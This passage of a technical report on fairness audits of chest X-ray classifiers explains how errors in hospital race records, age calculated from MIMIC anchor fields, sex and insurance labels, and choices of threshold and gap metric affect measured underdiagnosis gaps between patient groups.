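Other may also include patients who arrived too ill to answer a question about race, if staff recorded them as Unable to Obtain. In the hospital-stay data, 9.6% of X-rays in Other are from patients who died in the hospital, compared with 7.1% for White and 4.5% for Black patients. Patients in Other also died more often than patients in the other groups with the same predicted probability of No Finding. This could mean that the model underestimates illness in smaller racial groups, but it could also reflect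 the patients who were too ill to answer.

An auditor can avoid this ambiguity by separately reporting patients coded Other, patients with a no-answer code and patients with no entry.

### What broad groups hide

Even when every patient has a recorded race, a broad group can hide large differences within it. Movva and colleagues measured this in about 418,000 emergency visits by 201,000 adults from MIMIC-IV-ED. They compared four broad groups (White, Black, Hispanic/Latino and Asian) with 26 detailed ones, such as Cape Verdean, Korean and Salvadoran. They treated patients with only a broad code, such as Asian, as a separate detailed group.

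The study tested risk scores, which estimate how likely a patient is to need more care, and did not use X-rays. It had three outcomes:

- the patient is admitted to the hospital (about 45% of visits)
- the patient dies in the hospital or goes to intensive care within 12 hours (about 6%)
- the patient returns to the emergency department within 72 hours of going home (about 3%)

Two of the five scores, the National Early Warning Score and the Cardiac Arrest Risk Triage score, were existing formulas based on vital signs and age. The other three were statistical models, one for each outcome. The researchers trained them on 64 facts about each patient, which included blood pressure, past illnesses and the reason for the visit, but not race.

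The researchers measured performance with the false positive rate, the false negative rate, AUROC and AUPRC. The last two summarize how well a score ranks patients with the outcome above those without it. The researchers trained the models on 30% of the data and tested them on the other 70%, so that even small groups had enough test patients. They repeated this with 1,000 random splits and corrected for the large number of comparisons.

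Every broad group contained at least one detailed group with significantly different performance. All three models had lower AUPRC for Brazilian patients than for White patients as a whole. The model predicting hospital admission did worse for Colombian and Mexican patients than for Hispanic patients as a whole, but better for Salvadoran patients.

Movva and colleagues then compared variation within broad groups with variation between them. For each measure, they calculated the standard deviation across the four broad groups. They also calculated it across the detailed groups inside each broad group and averaged the four results. Three outcomes and four measures gave 12 comparisons for the trained models. Variation within broad groups was larger in 9 of them, sometimes more than twice as large.

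Small groups have noisier error rates, which alone could have produced this result. To check, the researchers shrank the broad groups to the average size of the detailed ones and repeated the calculation. The variation within broad groups was still larger in the same comparisons.

The average for a broad group can still be correct despite this result. The standard deviation gives a group of 250 Cuban patients the same weight as one of 117,403 White patients with no detailed code. About 93% of White patients are in that one large group, so leaving out the rest would barely change the overall performance for White patients. The finding matters most for people in the small groups, whose results the average hides.

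Group size didn't explain most of the differences. For hospital admission and for death or intensive care, none of the four measures was significantly correlated with group size. How often the outcome occurred explained the differences better. For example, Brazilian patients were admitted less often than White patients overall, and the model produced more false negatives and fewer false positives for Brazilian patients. The same symptoms also predicted different outcomes in different detailed groups.

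Similar differences could exist in X-ray audits, because illness rates also affect the error rates of image models. In MIMIC, Black patients with a Cape Verdean, Caribbean or African code had fewer other illnesses on record than those with only the general code. Movva and colleagues suggest that many patients with the more specific codes may be immigrants, who are often healthier than people born in the United States. An underdiagnosis rate for all Black patients therefore combines groups that differ in health.

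The study would be hard to repeat on MIMIC-CXR. If Koreans make up the same share of Asian patients as in the emergency records, about 15 of the 325 Asian patients in Lotfinia and colleagues' Boston test data are Korean, far too few for a reliable error rate. Movva and colleagues could set aside 70% of their data for testing because their simple models needed little training data. Neural networks for X-rays usually need much more. An auditor could still test on every patient by training several models on different parts of the data, so that each patient is in the test set once, and then pooling the results.

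## How accurate hospital race records are, and what errors do to a measured gap

No rule for choosing or grouping race codes can fix a code that was recorded incorrectly. Studies of other US hospitals and clinics suggest that race records are generally more reliable for White and Black patients than for smaller groups. Random errors make a fairness gap look smaller than it is, while errors related to the model's mistakes can make it look larger or even reversed.

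### Records compared with patients' own answers

The most direct way to check a race record is to ask the patient. Klinger and colleagues did this with 569 minority and low-income smokers at 13 primary care clinics in *Accuracy of race, ethnicity, and language preference in an electronic health record* (2014). Of these patients, 27.0% described themselves as African American, but the clinics' records listed only 20.4% that way.

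Hudson, van Staden and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems*, give two accuracy rates from that survey:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of self-described Black patients whom the record also lists as Black. It was 70.9%.
- **Specificity** is the share of all other patients whom the record correctly does not list as Black. It was 98.8%.

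The clinics therefore missed about 45 of 154 Black patients, but wrongly listed only about 5 of the other 415 as Black. For Hispanic patients, sensitivity was 83.8% and specificity 99.8%. Some mismatches may come from patients who belong to several groups, since 41% of the African American patients also identified with at least one other group.

Proumen, Connolly and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data*, surveyed 117 inpatients at a large teaching hospital in central New York, where registration clerks ask patients for their race and type in the answer. The recorded race differed from the patient's survey answer in 13% of cases. The record was right for most White and Black patients but wrong for every patient who reported more than one race, even though the hospital's software accepts several.

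A teaching hospital resembles the MIMIC hospital more than a primary care clinic does, but this sample included only about 15 Black patients. The survey team also did not interview 124 of the 241 patients it selected. One declined, and for the others, either the patient or the interviewer was unavailable. Some of those patients were away for scans or procedures and may have been sicker than the rest.

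In a much larger comparison, *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information* (Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues, 2026) linked the health records of 5.86 million primary care patients to their answers in US Census Bureau surveys. The health records had no race for 19.3% of patients. Among patients with race recorded in both sources, the two disagreed for 8.0%.

The study's counts give these rates for three groups:

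| Group | In the group by Census data, but not by health record | In the group by health record, and also by Census data |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1.7% | 93% |
| Asian | 14% | 91% |
| Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander | 43% | 18% |

The errors mostly made clinics' patients look less diverse than they were. Of the patients whose race differed between the two sources, two thirds were White in the health record but only 15% were White in the Census data.

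A hospital record can disagree with a census answer even when no clerk made a mistake. Census answers are imperfect too, partly because one person answers for the whole household. Ouyang and colleagues found that 5.1% of people had different races in the 2020 Census and another recent Census Bureau survey. People also change their answers. Hudson and colleagues cite national surveys, repeated several years apart, in which about 4% of Black, 12% of Asian and 20% of Hispanic respondents changed the race or ethnicity they reported.

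Some mismatches are clerical, though. *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* (Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen, 2025), a paper on medical AI, describes clerks who judged a patient's race by surname or appearance, and staff who felt uncomfortable asking. It also cites a New York City health system in which 66.5% of the patients who entered their own race and ethnicity chose categories that differed from their records. Results range from 8% to 66.5%, so no single figure can represent US health records in general.

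### Records compared across visits

Researchers can also check whether a hospital records the same race each time a patient comes in. Salhi, Macy and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency of Discordant Documentation of Patient Race and Ethnicity*, did this for emergency visits to 42 Michigan hospitals from December 2018 to November 2021. Among patients with at least two visits to the same hospital or health system, the entry changed for 6,913 of 403,587 adults (1.7%) and 8,523 of 121,839 children (7.0%).

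The paper also reports what share of the patients whose race entries changed were recorded in each racial group at their first visit. These shares are easy to misread as error rates for each group. The last column of this table gives the actual rates, calculated from the paper's patient counts.

| First entry | Share of all changed entries in that age group | Patients with this first entry | Share of them whose entry changed |
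|---|---|---|---|
| White adults | 32.3% | 276,664 | 0.8% |
| Adults coded Other | 22.7% | 10,223 | 15% |
| Multiracial adults | 17.7% | 3,260 | 38% |
| Black children | 25.8% | 43,399 | 5% |
| Children coded Other | 38.7% | 14,961 | 22% |

The University of Michigan's press release wrongly gives nearly 26% as the share of Black adults whose race entry changed. The figure comes from the children's data, where 25.8% of those with changed entries were first recorded as Black. It can't be the rate for Black adults, because the study had 89,212 of them. 26% would be about 23,000 people, more than three times the number of adults of all races whose entries changed.

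The paper doesn't give the number for Black adults, but it lists White, multiracial and Other as the largest shares of the changes among adults. Black adults must therefore account for less than 17.7% of those changes, so fewer than 1.4% of Black adults had a changed entry.

Consistent entries can still be wrong. If a clerk records the wrong race and nobody corrects it, the entries for later visits will match the first. In Massachusetts General Hospital's *Research Spotlight* (2024), the study's lead author, Rama Salhi, notes that this kind of study can't establish a patient's true race. The low rate in Michigan therefore doesn't contradict the higher rates in studies that asked patients.

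### What this means for the MIMIC hospital

None of these studies covers Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, and there seems to be no published comparison of the race in its records with the race its patients report. Any accuracy rate an auditor applies to MIMIC therefore comes from other institutions.

Error rates measured elsewhere may be far off for the MIMIC hospital, because accuracy depends on local forms and habits. *Race and Ethnicity Misclassification in Hospital Discharge Data*, a study of births in Florida, found that error rates varied widely between hospitals and warned against using statewide accuracy to judge a single hospital. In the Census comparison, 10 of 1,290 practices accounted for 28% of the Hispanic patients whose records listed them as non-Hispanic.

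The closest thing to a check on race records at the MIMIC hospital is Bear Don't Walk, Pichon and colleagues' *C-REACT* (2024), a set of 17,281 annotated sentences from doctors' notes. The notes cover 12,000 patients in MIMIC-III, the hospital's older database of intensive care patients. Four people without clinical training marked any mention of race, ethnicity, language or country of origin. Ten doctors separately assigned race and ethnicity categories to the sentences.

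Researchers can use these labels to fill in missing race entries in MIMIC-III, or to look for patients whose notes and race codes disagree. But what a clinician wrote in the notes may not match what the patient said. A clinician might also have copied the race from the registration record, in which case the note and the record would agree even if both were wrong. The notes date from 2001 to 2012, so they overlap with only the first two years of MIMIC-CXR.

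### How random errors shrink a gap

Suppose every patient belongs to group A or group B, and the model misses a share *a* of the abnormal X-rays in group A and a share *b* in group B. The true gap is *a* − *b*.

The auditor sees only recorded groups. Let *p* be the share of abnormal X-rays recorded as A that really come from group A, and *q* the share recorded as B that really come from group B. Suppose also that, within each true group, the model misses illness equally often whether the hospital recorded the patient's race correctly or not. The measured rates are then mixtures of the true ones:

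- recorded A: *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*
- recorded B: (1 − *q*)*a* + *qb*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

measured gap = (*p* + *q* − 1) × (*a* − *b*)

Suppose a share *p* of the patients in one recorded group truly belong to it, and a share *q* in the other. If the errors are random, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by *p* + *q* − 1. With perfect records, *p* and *q* are both 1 and the measured gap equals the true one. If 90% of each recorded group is correct, the measured gap is 80% of the true one. If *p* and *q* add up to 1, the recorded groups have the same mix of patients and the measured gap is zero. With two groups, random errors can't enlarge a gap or create one.

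The shares *p* and *q* are calculated among patients with the same recorded group, while sensitivity and specificity are calculated among patients with the same true group. To convert between them, the auditor also needs the size of each group.

Suppose a model reads 10,000 abnormal X-rays, 20% of them from Black patients. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* reports a similar share, 22.4%, for emergency visits in MIMIC-IV. Suppose also that the model misses illness in 30% of the X-rays from Black patients and 20% of the others, and that the hospital's race records are as accurate as those in Klinger's study.

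| | Recorded as Black | Recorded as another race | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays of Black patients | 1,418 | 582 | 2,000 |
| X-rays of other patients | 96 | 7,904 | 8,000 |
| **All abnormal X-rays** | **1,514** | **8,486** | **10,000** |
| Missed by the model | 445 | 1,755 | 2,200 |
| **Measured underdiagnosis rate** | **29.4%** | **20.7%** | |

Here *p* is 1,418 / 1,514, or 0.937, and *q* is 7,904 / 8,486, or 0.931. The factor is about 0.87, so the true gap of 10 percentage points appears as 8.7.

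This loss is modest, even though the records miss almost three in ten Black patients, because most of those patients end up in the much larger comparison group, where they have little effect on the average. The survey included about 154 Black patients, so the sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 78%, but the factor would still be between 0.85 and 0.89.

Audits usually have more than two groups, and errors involving a third group can create a gap between the other two. Suppose a model misses 20% of illness in both Black and White patients but 40% in Hispanic patients. If one in ten X-rays in the recorded White group comes from a Hispanic patient, the measured miss rate for White patients rises to 22%. The model then seems to do worse on White patients than on Black patients, although its true miss rate is the same for both.

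### Why small groups lose more

A hypothetical group makes up 3% of patients, and its race label has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 98%. The group's size is realistic, since Asian patients account for only 4.5% of MIMIC-IV emergency visits.

| | Recorded in the group | Recorded outside it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays of group members | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| X-rays of other patients | 194 | 9,506 | 9,700 |
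| **All abnormal X-rays** | **344** | **9,656** | **10,000** |

Only 44% of the X-rays recorded in the group come from patients who belong to it, so *p* is 0.44. With *q* at 0.98, the measured gap is about 0.42 times the true gap. A true gap of 10 points would appear as 4.2 points, which an auditor might dismiss as small.

When a group is small, wrongly including other patients shrinks the measured gap more than missing true members does. If the hospital found every true member but still wrongly included 2% of other patients, the factor would rise only to 0.61. If it still missed half of the members but wrongly included only 0.2% of other patients, the factor would be 0.87.

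*Racial Misclassification of American Indian and Alaska Native People* describes errors in the Rochester Epidemiology Project, a collection of medical records. Of 1,271 people recorded at least once as American Indian or Alaska Native, the researchers judged that 225 (17.7%) were misclassified. Many of these 225 needed interpreters for languages from the Indian subcontinent or Southeast Asia, so staff may have misunderstood "Indian." Depending on the year, 8% to 23% of the misclassified people smoked, compared with 39% to 47% of the remaining group. Without the manual check, the researchers would have underestimated smoking among Native patients.

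The Census comparison shows the same effect on a gap between two groups. When race came from health records, type 2 diabetes was 1.4 percentage points more common among Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients than among White patients. With race from Census data, the gap was 5.5 points. Errors in recorded race account for only part of the change, because the Census data also supplied race for patients whose health records had none. Among those patients, diabetes was nearly twice as common in Pacific Islanders as in White people.

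### When recording errors and model errors are related

The formula fails if the patients with wrong race entries are unusually easy or hard for the model to diagnose. This could easily happen in an emergency department. A patient who arrives too ill to talk can't correct a clerk's guess, and may also have disease so advanced that any model would detect it. Other patients might have a wrong entry because their stay was brief, and their disease might be subtle.

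The next table uses the same 10,000 X-rays and recording errors as the example with Klinger's rates. The model always misses 30% of illness in Black patients overall and 20% in everyone else. The only change is how often it misses illness in the 582 X-rays of Black patients whom the hospital recorded as another race.

| Missed among Black patients with a wrong entry | Missed among Black patients with a correct entry | Measured rate, recorded Black | Measured rate, recorded other | Measured gap |
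|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30.0% | 29.4% | 20.7% | 8.7 points |
| 5% | 40.3% | 39.0% | 19.0% | 20.0 points |
| 60% | 17.7% | 17.8% | 22.7% | −4.9 points |

In the second row, the Black patients misrecorded as another race are those whose illness the model detects more easily. Leaving them out of the recorded Black group makes the gap look twice as large as it is. In the third row, the misrecorded patients are harder cases, so the model seems to do better on Black patients than on others. The measured gap reverses once the model misses more than about 49% of illness in the misrecorded patients.

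Errors in recorded race that are related to the model's errors can also make a gap appear where none exists. If the model missed 20% of illness in both groups, but only 5% in Black patients whose race was recorded incorrectly, the auditor would measure a gap of 6.8 points.

No one has tested whether such a relation exists in MIMIC, but there are reasons to suspect it. In the Census comparison, 22% of mismatched patients were 65 or older, compared with 36% of patients whose entries matched. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found higher underdiagnosis rates in younger patients. If misrecorded patients in Boston are also younger, and staff mostly record them as White, the White group may include extra patients whose illness is more likely to be missed. That would hide part of a gap between White patients and others, as in the third row of the table. The effect is probably much weaker than in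 that row, because an age difference alone is unlikely to double the rate of missed illness.

Late entries can cause a similar problem. In *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?*, Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025) studied 5.3 million adults in primary care whose race was eventually recorded in a national registry. Race was recorded late for 73% of them, and at least 60 days late for more than half. Patients with delays were older and less healthy.

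To measure the effect, the researchers compared racial groups in the first quarter of 2018 using only the race entries available when the quarter ended, which covered 59% of the patients. They then repeated the comparison with complete race data and the same health outcomes. The early estimates of how common an outcome was within a racial group were off by 2.15 percentage points on average. The average error in the difference between two groups ranged from 0.57 points for diabetes to 2.06 points for electrocardiograms.

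Delays probably matter less for MIMIC, which researchers use years after the visits, than for a hospital that checks a model's errors every few months.

### Correcting for recording errors

If an auditor knows how often the hospital records each group correctly, the true error rates can be recovered. Celis, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes*, arrange these probabilities in a table, or matrix, in which each row is a true group and each column a recorded group. They developed the method to train fairer classifiers, but the same calculation works for an audit. With Klinger's rates, it amounts to two equations:

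- recorded Black = 0.709 × Black + 0.012 × other
- recorded other = 0.291 × Black + 0.988 × other

The auditor solves the equations once for all abnormal X-rays and once for the missed ones. The recorded totals of 1,514 and 8,486 abnormal X-rays give true totals of 2,000 and 8,000. The recorded counts of 445 and 1,755 missed X-rays give true counts of about 600 and 1,600. Dividing the missed X-rays by the totals gives underdiagnosis rates of 30% and 20%, which recovers the full 10-point gap. The method also works with more than two groups, as long as the hospital records more than half of each group correctly.

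The correction still assumes that recording errors are unrelated to model errors. If they are related, the correction can make the result worse. In the case where the measured gap was 20 points, it would raise the gap to 23, further from the true 10. The auditor could avoid this by estimating separate probabilities for the X-rays the model missed and those it caught, but this takes more data.

The main obstacle to correcting the gap is getting the data, because estimating the probabilities requires asking a sample of patients for their race and comparing their answers with the records. A random sample of 1,000 patients would include only about 30 from a group that makes up 3% of patients, so an estimated sensitivity of 50% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. With a factor of 0.42, the correction also multiplies the measured gap by 2.4 and the uncertainty around it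 by at least as much.

Other methods need different data:

- **Imputation** estimates a patient's race from other information. A common version uses first name, surname and address, and counts each patient partly in every group according to the estimated probabilities. When Gosciak and colleagues used it to fill in late race entries, it significantly reduced the average error in group differences for only three of six health outcomes. MIMIC users can't try it, because the database has no names or addresses.
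- **Noise-tolerant training** aims to produce a fair model despite errors in the group labels. Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023), in *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, compared 14 classifiers on four datasets while adding errors to the recorded sex. One of the three noise-tolerant methods did consistently well, but so did two ordinary fairness methods and one that used no group labels at all. These methods change the model, so they don't help an auditor who wants to measure the gap in an existing one.

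Tsalidis and colleagues would rather prevent the errors, so they recommend that hospitals let patients report their own race and train staff to ask for it and explain why. They also want developers of medical AI to disclose the quality of their race data. For MIMIC, only the hospital could provide the missing accuracy figures, because outside researchers are not allowed to identify or contact the patients.

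Until the hospital does so, an auditor can repeat the correction with a range of plausible accuracy rates to see how much the result changes. For Black patients, correcting with Klinger's rates would raise a measured gap of 8.7 points to 10, which would rarely change the conclusion. For a group that makes up only 3% of patients, a measured gap of 4 points could mean a true gap of 4 points or nearly 10, depending on accuracy rates that nobody has measured in Boston.

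## Age, sex and insurance as group labels

Age and sex are easier to obtain than race. MIMIC-IV records both for every patient, including those who were never admitted to the hospital, so an age comparison can include many X-rays that a race comparison leaves out. But auditors have to calculate age themselves, and the method affects the result. In two audits of almost the same Boston images, patients over 80 account for 6.96% of the images in one and 13.49% in the other.

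### Calculating age from the anchor fields

MIMIC-IV has no birth dates. Its patients table has three fields instead, which MIMIC defines in its documentation:

- **Anchor year** is one year in the patient's shifted calendar, such as 2153.
- **Anchor age** is the patient's age in that year.
- **Anchor year group** is the three-year window of real time in which the anchor year falls, such as 2008 to 2010.

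The X-ray's date uses the same shifted calendar, so the auditor can calculate

age at X-ray = anchor age + (year of X-ray − anchor year)

In the documentation's example, a patient was 60 in 2153, which stands for a real year between 2008 and 2010. If this patient had an X-ray in 2156, the formula gives an age of 60 + (2156 − 2153) = 63. The X-ray was actually taken between 2011 and 2013, but the auditor doesn't need the real dates to calculate the age.

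The calculated age can be wrong by a year in either direction. Without a birth date, the auditor can't tell whether the patient had already had a birthday that year when the X-ray was taken, so the patient in the example could be 62, 63 or 64. *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay* handles this by assuming that everyone was born on January 1.

A one-year error matters only near the edge of an age group. Patients aged 60 to 80 account for about 39% of MIMIC-CXR images, or roughly 2% for each year of age. If half of the 79-year-olds were labeled as 80, the oldest group's share of images would grow by about one percentage point.

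The ages of very old patients are less exact. US privacy rules treat ages over 89 as identifying, so Johnson and colleagues gave everyone over 89 in the anchor year an anchor age of 91. A patient who was 97 in the anchor year would therefore be listed as 93, not 99, at an X-ray two years later. This makes average ages slightly too low, but it has little effect on audits whose oldest group is 80 and over. Patients aged 90 or more made about 3% of the emergency visits in the 2025 study.

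### Using age at first admission

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues write that age in their MIMIC-CXR data is the patient's age at first admission. For Stanford's CheXpert, they had the age at the time of the X-ray. The difference can put an X-ray in the wrong group, as with this invented patient, who first entered the hospital in 2140 at the age of 76:

| Year of X-ray | Age at X-ray | Group by age at X-ray | Group by age at first admission |
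|---|---|---|---|
| 2143 | 79 | 60–80 | 60–80 |
| 2146 | 82 | over 80 | 60–80 |
| 2148 | 84 | over 80 | 60–80 |

The team may have used the anchor age without adjusting it. They mention missing data only for race and insurance, even though many of their patients had no hospital admission from which to take an age. The anchor age, the only age in the patients table, is available for those patients too.

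### Why two audits disagree about the over-80s

The 6.96% comes from the 2021 audit by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, and the 13.49% comes from *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022). Both teams also studied CheXpert, which is a useful check. The table combines the 2021 audit's two youngest groups.

| Age group | Boston, 2021 audit | Boston, 2022 study | Stanford, 2021 audit | Stanford, 2022 study |
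|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 21.71% | 14.75% | 14.05% | 13.88% |
| 40–60 | 37.20% | 32.35% | 31.00% | 31.07% |
| 60–80 | 34.12% | 39.41% | 38.94% | 39.01% |
| Over 80 | 6.96% | 13.49% | 16.01% | 16.05% |

Both teams must have counted images, because women are about 48% of the total in both teams' tables but a majority of MIMIC-CXR patients. This rules out the possible explanation that one team counted patients and the other counted images. *CheXclusion* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives the same Boston percentages as the 2021 audit and describes them as proportions of patients, but that description is probably a mistake.

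The age groups don't explain the difference either. If only one team had put 80-year-olds in the oldest group, the two teams' Stanford figures should differ by at least a percentage point, but they differ by 0.04 points.

The 2022 study also has 4,348 more Boston images. Even if all of them came from patients over 80, they would add only 1.1 points to the 2021 figure. At least 5.4 of the 6.5 points must therefore come from the two teams assigning different ages to the same patients.

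Ages are lower throughout the 2021 audit than in the 2022 study. Patients over 60 account for 41% of the Boston images in the 2021 audit and 53% in the 2022 study. Assuming patients are spread evenly within each age group, the 2021 ages appear to be roughly four to six years lower on average.

Using age at first admission would produce a difference in this direction, but perhaps not one this large. MIMIC-IV begins in 2008 and the X-rays date from 2011 to 2016, so an average difference of five years would require most patients to have been first admitted in or soon after 2008. The 2022 study doesn't explain how it calculated age, and its method may account for part of the difference.

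The 2021 audit has about 26,000 images in its oldest group, compared with about 51,000 in the 2022 study. If the later ages are right, the 2021 audit put about half of the X-rays from patients over 80 in younger groups. The errors are largest for patients who return to the hospital for years, and these patients are often chronically ill. Their X-rays could make a younger group look easier or harder to diagnose than it is. If every patient's age were recorded as five years too low, the gap between age groups might not change much, because neighboring groups would shift together.

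### Which ages the groups contain

The youngest group in the 2021 audit, labelled "0–20 years", makes up 2.20% of the Boston images, or about 8,200, but probably contains no children. The 2022 study used nearly all of MIMIC-CXR, and its age groups start at 18 and add up to 100%. The emergency records also cover only adults. MIMIC-IV included newborns until version 2.0, but they are unlikely to have had a chest X-ray in an adult emergency department.

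The group therefore seems to consist of people who were 18 to 20 at their first admission, some of whom were in their mid-twenties by the time of the X-ray. Its high underdiagnosis rate is a finding about young adults and gives no information about children, on whom there is little evidence in general. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (Lu, Hua and Erdman) cites a 2023 review of 692 medical AI devices, of which only 22 had both a transparent evaluation on children and US approval for use on them.

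The width of the age groups also affects the size of the gap. Suppose a model's underdiagnosis rate is 30% for patients aged 18 to 40, 24% for those aged 40 to 60, 18% for those aged 60 to 80, and 12% for those over 80. The gap between the youngest and oldest groups is 18 percentage points. If the auditor instead compares patients under 60 with those over 60, the rates are about 25% and 16%, and the gap shrinks to about 9 points. These averages are weighted by the number of abnormal X-rays at each age in the 2022 study.

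Age gaps from two audits are comparable only if both audits use the same age groups. An auditor should state which group includes patients aged exactly 40, 60 or 80, since labels such as "40–60" and "60–80" overlap.

### What an age gap means

A gap between age groups is harder to interpret than one between race groups, because patients and their images change so much with age. In the 2022 study, 63% of images from patients aged 18 to 40 have the No Finding label, compared with 23% of those from patients aged 80 and over. The share with a fracture rises from 1.0% to 2.3%, while the share with a collapsed lung changes little.

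Older patients are also more likely to have X-rays taken on a ward, since they are admitted more often. In the emergency records, 13% of visits by patients aged 18 to 29 ended in a hospital stay, compared with 61% of visits by patients in their eighties. Someone too weak to stand usually has the X-ray in bed, with the beam passing from front to back, which makes the heart look larger and often gives a poorer image.

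For these reasons, a model that detects abnormalities equally well at every age can have an age gap. Suppose it misses 30% of abnormalities in every age group, and outputs No Finding only when it misses all the abnormalities in an X-ray. It then wrongly outputs No Finding for 30% of X-rays with one abnormality and 9% of those with two (0.3 × 0.3, if the misses are independent).

| | Younger patients | Older patients |
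|---|---|---|
| Abnormal X-rays with one abnormality | 80% | 40% |
| Abnormal X-rays with two abnormalities | 20% | 60% |
| **Underdiagnosis rate** | **25.8%** | **17.4%** |

The 8.4-point gap arises entirely because older patients have more health problems. This may help explain why Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found more underdiagnosis in young patients, although nobody seems to have tested this explanation on their model.

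The same example shows why equal rates can be misleading. If the underdiagnosis rate were 25.8% in both groups, the model would be missing about 40% of individual abnormalities in older patients, compared with 30% in younger ones. An auditor would find no gap, even though the model was worse at reading older patients' X-rays.

The disease labels may also be less reliable for older patients. In the 2022 study, a radiologist checked 1,200 reports that software had labeled No Finding, and the labels were least accurate for patients aged 80 and over. AuntMinnie's *NLPs show age bias when annotating chest x-rays* reports a similar result for four labeling tools, which were 83% to 94% accurate overall but did poorly on patients over 80. Some apparent model errors in this group are therefore probably labeling errors.

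Researchers disagree about whether to remove performance gaps between age groups. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* advises against trying to remove every gap. It notes that X-rays of older patients with several illnesses, for example, may be harder to classify, and warns that forcing equal performance could leave everyone worse off. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that equal underdiagnosis rates across age groups are still desirable, because a group whose illnesses the model misses more often is at a disadvantage even if the cause is a difference in disease prevalence.

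The two positions are partly compatible. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also expect AUROC to vary with age, since some groups are harder to diagnose. Such a gap can still harm patients, because a 25-year-old whose pneumonia the model misses waits longer for treatment whatever the cause. A hospital that knows about the gap can have a doctor check younger patients' No Finding results sooner.

Age gaps are worth reporting for two further reasons. *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay* points out that Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which covers age as well as race and sex, makes US health providers responsible for discrimination that results from their use of AI decision tools. Age can also explain part of a race gap. Suppose a model misses illness in 30% of abnormal X-rays from patients under 60 and 20% of those from older patients, regardless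 of race. If patients under 60 account for 60% of one racial group's abnormal X-rays and 30% of another's, the two groups' underdiagnosis rates will be 26% and 23%.

An auditor can narrow down the causes of a performance gap between age groups by comparing them within the same type of X-ray, such as frontal images of patients standing up in the emergency department. If the gap disappears, differences in how and where patients had their X-rays probably caused it. If it remains, the mix of diseases, the labels or the model could explain it. The overall gap is still worth reporting, because a hospital would use the model on all of its patients.

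### Sex

MIMIC-IV's patients table has a one-letter gender field, which MIMIC defines as the patient's "genotypical sex". Read literally, that definition would require a chromosome test for every patient. The documentation for the emergency records describes that database's gender field as the patient's administrative gender in the hospital system. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues call the sex data self-reported.

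Both fields most likely come from the hospital's registration records. If so, a transgender patient's entry could reflect either sex at birth or current gender. Brown University counted 191,984 women and 172,643 men in the patients table, which together make up everyone in MIMIC-IV, so there is no other category.

The patients table records sex once per person, while the emergency records do so once per visit, so the two can disagree. An auditor should use one field throughout and report which one. Errors are probably too rare to matter much for a comparison of men and women. If 1% of the entries in each group were wrong at random, the measured gap would still be 98% of the true one. Auditors can't use these data to measure how well a model works for transgender or nonbinary patients.

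### Insurance

Audits use insurance as a rough measure of income, mainly because Medicaid, a public program, covers people with low incomes. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues call it an "imperfect proxy". Like race in the admissions table, insurance is missing for people who never stayed in the hospital.

Medicare is a poor proxy for income because it covers most Americans from the age of 65, whatever their income, along with some younger people with disabilities. In the 2021 audit, 46% of the images with a known insurance type came from Medicare patients. The researchers left these patients out of their underdiagnosis results by insurance type because the group's underdiagnosis rate would largely reflect age.

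That leaves Medicaid, with 9% of images, and Other, with 45%. Other is hard to use as a comparison group because it can include both well-paid employees with private insurance and people with no insurance. Version 3.0 of MIMIC-IV partly solved this by expanding the categories to Medicare, Medicaid, Private, Self-pay, No charge and Other. An auditor can now compare Medicaid with private insurance among patients under 65, which largely removes the effect of Medicare. The auditor can also combine the last four categories to compare results with an older audit, though this may not reproduce the old Other group exactly.

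Insurance also changes over time. A patient might have Medicaid during a stay at 64 and Medicare during the next stay at 66. Using the first entry would put all their X-rays in the low-income group, while using the last would put them all in the Medicare group. The entry from the stay closest to the X-ray is usually better because it reflects the patient's coverage at the time.

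## How audits compute a gap and how precise it is

Once every X-ray in the test set has a group label, the auditor can calculate each group's error rate and subtract one from another. When there are more than two groups, the result depends on how the auditor defines the gap. It also depends on chance, because some groups have only a few dozen X-rays in the test set.

### Choosing a threshold

To compare error rates, the auditor needs a threshold for the model's scores, usually chosen on validation images separate from the test set. Most audits use one threshold for all groups but choose it in different ways. In *CheXclusion*, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used the threshold with the highest F1 score for each finding, where F1 is the harmonic mean of the true positive rate and the share of positive outputs that are correct. Lotfinia and colleagues set the threshold so that 80% of validation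 X-rays with the finding scored at or above it. In *meval*, a software package for comparing groups, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) chose the threshold that maximized the geometric mean of the true positive and true negative rates.

A lower threshold for No Finding raises the underdiagnosis rate in every group, but not necessarily by the same amount. Two audits of the same model can therefore report different gaps if they use different threshold rules.

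### Ways to define the gap

Suppose there are *K* groups with error rates *r*₁ to *r*ₖ. These are the main definitions:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Two-group difference | *r*₁ − *r*₂ |
| Distance from the median group | *r*ⱼ − median(*r*₁, …, *r*ₖ) |
| Best minus worst group | max(*r*) − min(*r*) |
| Worst-group performance | max(*r*) |

*CheXclusion* measures gaps in true positive rate, using the difference between the two groups for sex and each group's distance from the median for race, age and insurance. Lotfinia and colleagues subtract the worst group's result from the best group's.

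The measures can rank models differently. Here are invented underdiagnosis rates for three models, with the best result on each measure in bold:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 18% | 14% | 28% |
| Black | 19% | 24% | 31% |
| Hispanic | 18% | 18% | 30% |
| Asian | 26% | 20% | 29% |
| Black minus White | **1 point** | 10 points | 3 points |
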